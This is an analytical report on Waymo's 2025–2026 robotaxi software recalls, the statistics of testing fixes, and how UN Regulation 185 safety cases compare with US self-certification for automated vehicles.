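News reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing on construction zones. Rivers takes a figure of 4,488 from the November documents, and a Chinese report on NHTSA's hand-signal notice, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), has the same number. These recalls and an earlier one about flooded roads compare as follows:

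| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April; final remedy in development at the time of filing |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, 16 to 29 June |
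| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | New software, complete by 6 November |

### One in 50 school buses

A fleet can have a serious problem with school buses and still have an excellent crash rate, because it rarely meets a stopped school bus and most illegal passes don't end in a crash. To use invented numbers, suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, or 1,000 times a week. If it illegally passes one in 50, it makes 20 illegal passes a week. If one in 1,000 of those passes injures a child, a child would be injured about once every 50 school weeks, which most people would consider intolerable.

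The problem would barely change the number of crashes per million miles. It would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, which would raise a rate like Waymo's, about 0.67, by 1.5%. Even if engineers knew the earlier rate exactly, they would need about 25 billion miles of driving before the margin of error shrank to the size of that increase. At two million miles a week, that would take more than 200 years.

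Measuring failures per encounter would reveal the problem almost at once. At a failure rate of one in 50, this fleet would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 149 encounters, and it would have that many encounters in a single school day. After a fix, about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure, which would take three weeks, would give 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000.

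Calculating such a rate requires counting the buses the cars stopped for as well as the ones they passed. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The total number of incidents is confidential, though, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate.

Comparisons with human drivers need the same kind of count. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people. But calculating how often human drivers pass illegally would also require counting those who stopped. Waymo can also find the cause of a mistake and correct it in every car, an important difference from human drivers that the comparison would leave out.

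Even a rate per encounter can hide a weakness in one kind of encounter. If 2% of the fleet's encounters began on a side street, as in Atlanta, only 60 of the 3,000 would be of this kind. A car that still failed in one in 50 of these would have about a 30% chance of handling all 60 without failing. Engineers therefore need separate counts for buses ahead, oncoming buses and buses at junctions, and some will be small for a long time.

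### No collisions, and a fix within eight weeks

The same events can also be read as a success. Waymo reports no collisions in either the school-bus recall or the closed-lane recall. It also says that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which is plausible given how seldom they hit pedestrians. Waymo found the first known event that it attributes to the August release through its own monitoring, and its engineers had a fix in every car within about eight weeks of that event, whereas human drivers who pass school buses can't all improve that quickly.

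Waymo can also restrict its cars faster than it can repair them. On 20 April 2026, an empty car slowed but still drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo stopped its whole fleet from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A carmaker whose customers own the cars would find such a restriction much harder to impose.

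This is a strong argument about how fast Waymo responds, but the absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented a total of 25 illegal passes. If none of them led to a collision, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The actual chance is presumably lower, but 25 passes are too few to tell whether it is one in 100 or one in 100,000. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and neither agency has linked that crash to the school-bus fault.

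Fast updates also spread mistakes. The August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus problem, reached most of the fleet within about a month. The fast update in November helped only because the new software was better than the version it replaced.

### What a fix has to pass

Engineers can test a fix by rerunning the recorded incidents in a simulator. The old software should fail, which shows that the simulation reproduces the problem, and the new software should pass. But engineers have usually studied those same incidents to write the fix, so a pass is weak evidence that the new software will handle different ones.

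Engineers can get better evidence by setting some incidents aside and not looking at them until the fix is ready, but a small number of incidents limits what this can show. If they set aside eight, a fix that works in only 69% of similar incidents would still have a 5% chance of handling all eight. They therefore need new examples, with buses in other lanes, at junctions, with some of the lights hidden, or with a driver who edges forward before the stop arm folds away. A track test with a real bus would also check the cameras and the remote assistant's screen.

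Waymo then has to check that each fix made nothing else worse. The school-bus fix makes a car more likely to stay stopped when it seems to be in another vehicle's way. That is right for a bus with its stop arm out, but it could be wrong for an ambulance behind the car, or for an empty bus whose driver has left the lights on. Similarly, after the freeway fix, a car that gives more weight to cones may give less to debris or to a vehicle drifting into its lane. Waymo therefore needed to rerun tests that had nothing to do with buses or roadworks. The August release shows that a change in one part of the software can easily cause a failure that the old tests don't cover.

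Waymo could also test new software by releasing it to only part of the fleet at first. If half the invented fleet had the new software for a week, each half would meet about 500 stopped school buses. The cars with the old software would be expected to pass about ten of them, so a week with no failures in the updated cars would be convincing evidence of an improvement. The drawback is that the other cars would keep passing school buses during the test. Waymo could avoid this by keeping those cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had asked, but then it would have nothing to compare the updated cars with.

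In the school-bus case, Waymo itself decided when the evidence was good enough. It updated every car more than three weeks before it filed the recall, and NHTSA did not open its query into whether the fix was adequate until almost a year after the update.

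## The United Nations regulation on automated driving

A new United Nations regulation requires a government authority to approve a vehicle's automated driving system before the company sells it, and no set number of miles driven guarantees approval. In the United States, Waymo could put its August 2025 software on the road without first asking a federal regulator.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for draft Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026. It covers systems at Level 3 and above and is not yet in force. In an official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. A single country can also opt out. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE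 adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to apply within about a month, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible.

The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries that don't use the UN approval system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this text as a non-binding template that each country may choose to turn into law.

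| Where | Rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea and other countries that apply the UN regulation | Approval before sale, which the others must recognise | End of January 2027, unless too many object |
| United States and Canada | None from the UN text unless they write their own | None set |
| China | Its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, based on the draft template but more detailed | 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle, 1 July 2028 for all |

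The Chinese dates come from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. An earlier EU law on approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, has many of the same elements.

### What the authority examines

The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, but the rules set no crash rate to meet. Draft guidance from July, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves it to makers to explain how they have applied the standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template has no numerical performance requirements.

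The main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Because its main claim is about the whole system, it covers interactions between parts, and a maker can't support it just by showing that the detector and the planner each passed their own tests. However, the safety case can cover a dangerous combination only if someone has thought of it.

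Auditors also examine the maker's safety management system, meaning how the company finds hazards, makes safety decisions and controls changes, from development until long after release. Such an audit would probably have revealed that Uber's self-driving group had no safety division. The audit is also the natural place to check how a company chooses and updates outside software, although two older UN regulations, 155 on cybersecurity and 156 on software updates, contain more specific duties. Outside software is where the scheme's answer to the four difficulties is weakest. A company with an excellent process could still have installed the altered version of xz, because it was an official release.

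The regulation's testing rules address the problem of untested scenarios. Makers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and explain how they chose their scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes the regulation at length, reports that they must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their claim of reasonable coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its statement that "miles driven is not evidence" is its own interpretation. The passages it quotes don't exclude mileage, and road tests are required, but a company can't rely on a large total without explaining which situations it covers.

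The manufacturer still chooses the coverage measure and the target. Since engineers don't agree on how to measure coverage, the manufacturer could choose a measure that makes its tests look thorough.

The authority's track and road tests are a partial check. The assessor picks scenarios after reading the safety case, and can test the car inside its operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a European Commission paper. These tests can expose a false claim, but there are too few to measure a risk. A car that passed 20 independent runs of one situation could still fail it up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. A June amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools can't do.

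After release, makers must monitor their vehicles and report serious events to the authorities. The cars must also carry a recorder for safety data. The monitoring and recorded data should help with scenarios nobody listed. They could also reduce reliance on miles driven, because near misses are more common than crashes.

The European Commission tested some early-warning measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one was based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. This is useful, but most alarms could still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. The measure would also miss a car that passes a stopped school bus on an empty road.

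### One claim and the doubts about it

The best-known guide to writing a safety case for a driverless vehicle is UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as lead author. It contains long lists of hazards and other topics, and makers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no required mileage or pass marks for driving tests. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York, offers reusable patterns for the arguments in a safety case.

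A small argument of this kind could be about the pedestrian who steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. The claim is that a car doing up to 30 miles an hour will stop before it reaches them. With firm braking, the car has about half a second to react. The maker divides the claim into three:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | 3,000 simulated pedestrians, none detected late | Real pedestrians may be harder to detect |
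| The car starts braking within another 0.2 seconds | Timing records from tests of the planner and brakes | The computer may be slower on a crowded street |
| The brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared | Track tests on dry tarmac | The road may be wet |

Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn a claim a defeater, and the wet road is one. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 18 metres to stop and has only 0.15 seconds to react, so the claim is false in the rain. The maker could keep the car off wet roads or limit it to 26 miles an hour on them, which would let it stop in a little over 19 metres. But the speed limit works only if the car can detect a wet road, and that new claim needs evidence too.

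Even if all three pieces of evidence are correct, the car could still react too slowly on a crowded street, because nobody measured the delays together. The maker has to test for this differently, by timing the complete car on a busy street.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show after release that a claim is wrong. Suppose the maker claims that the car reacts too slowly in at most one in 1,000 such encounters. If the fleet then records 12 slow reactions in 2,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false, and the maker can learn this without waiting for a crash.

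A pure end-to-end network would complicate this argument, because it may have no separate detection step that can be timed. Japan has raised similar concerns at the UN about finding the cause of a crash and reproducing the network's behaviour. It proposes working out the problems before considering amendments.

Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Its main claim is also the absence of unreasonable risk. It divides hazards into those that come from the system's architecture, the car's driving and the running of the service. The last group matters because remote assistants can make mistakes, as one did in Austin. Waymo also treats its pre-release safety estimate as a prediction to check against later driving, much as UL 4600 does with its indicators. The paper explains the method but doesn't give the full argument and evidence for any particular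 release, so outsiders can't use it to check what Waymo had claimed about school buses before the August 2025 update.

### Who checks the argument

The company that writes the safety case also wants the approval. Leveson has long criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be dangerous.

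UL 4600 is meant to address this with lists of hazards, indicators and a requirement for independent assessment, though the assessor doesn't have to come from an outside firm. Koopman also argues that a driving test could not replace the safety case, because an examiner who passes a teenager after a short drive assumes that the teenager has ordinary human judgement, and nobody can assume that about software. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so much depends on who the assessors are and what they can see.

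Under the UN system, countries have to trust one another's assessors. In January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This means small countries don't each have to hire specialists in machine learning, but a car approved by a poorly staffed authority could go on sale in every country that applies the regulation.

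Access could become harder if suppliers can get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle. A British paper on the idea warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. It suggests testing the system in the vehicle even after separate approval. The conflict between Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking shows why this testing would be essential.

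According to another British paper, some requirements in the regulation have no matching instructions for assessing them. An assessor could therefore complete every listed check and still leave a requirement unexamined. Guidance for assessors is in development, but the UN working group planned for it to be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

A safety case can also be finished and approved while the system is dangerous. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, which led people to treat the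 safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser was involved but failed to prevent this.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risks. UL 4600's long lists make it harder to forget a hazard, but they fit poorly with his advice because they also make it easier to produce a document that nobody reads properly. The indicators seem a better safeguard, because a fleet's slow reactions can contradict a claim, however well written.

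The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they aren't the "definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, because an approval means an authority found the maker's argument acceptable, and the authority may be wrong.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. No federal standard covers automated driving systems, so NHTSA acts mainly after release, by investigating defects and pressing for recalls. States can require permits, as California does. Federal law also requires safety standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so a rule that required a convincing argument would be hard to fit into the American system.

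Self-certification let Waymo collect the driverless miles that now provide the best evidence that such cars can reduce injuries. A cautious authority might have delayed this testing for years. But with self-certification, the regulator may learn of a problem only after the cars are on the road, as happened with the Atlanta school bus.

Approval before sale would not necessarily have prevented that incident, because the fault arrived in an update to cars already in service. Approval could have helped only if the maker had recognised that the update needed a fresh assessment. The UN group plans to address system updates, and the thresholds for them, in a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies develop and change their AI, partly to avoid approving every new version of a model. That would be practical for companies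 that update their software every few weeks, but the authority would again be relying on the company's process to catch such a mistake.

The United States took part in writing the UN rules and supported them. In January 2026, NHTSA asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* whether the draft template was technically sound, compatible with American standards and likely to affect innovation. Countries in the 1998 agreement behind the template are expected to start the process of adopting it or explain in writing why they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its own regulations.

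In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. NHTSA also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form. Lighter reporting would save companies work, but it could leave outsiders with less evidence, and the United States relies on finding defects after release.

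On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed update includes chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and construction zones, so American companies may end up with advice that resembles the UN rules but that they don't have to follow. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027, six months after the UN regulation is due to take effect.
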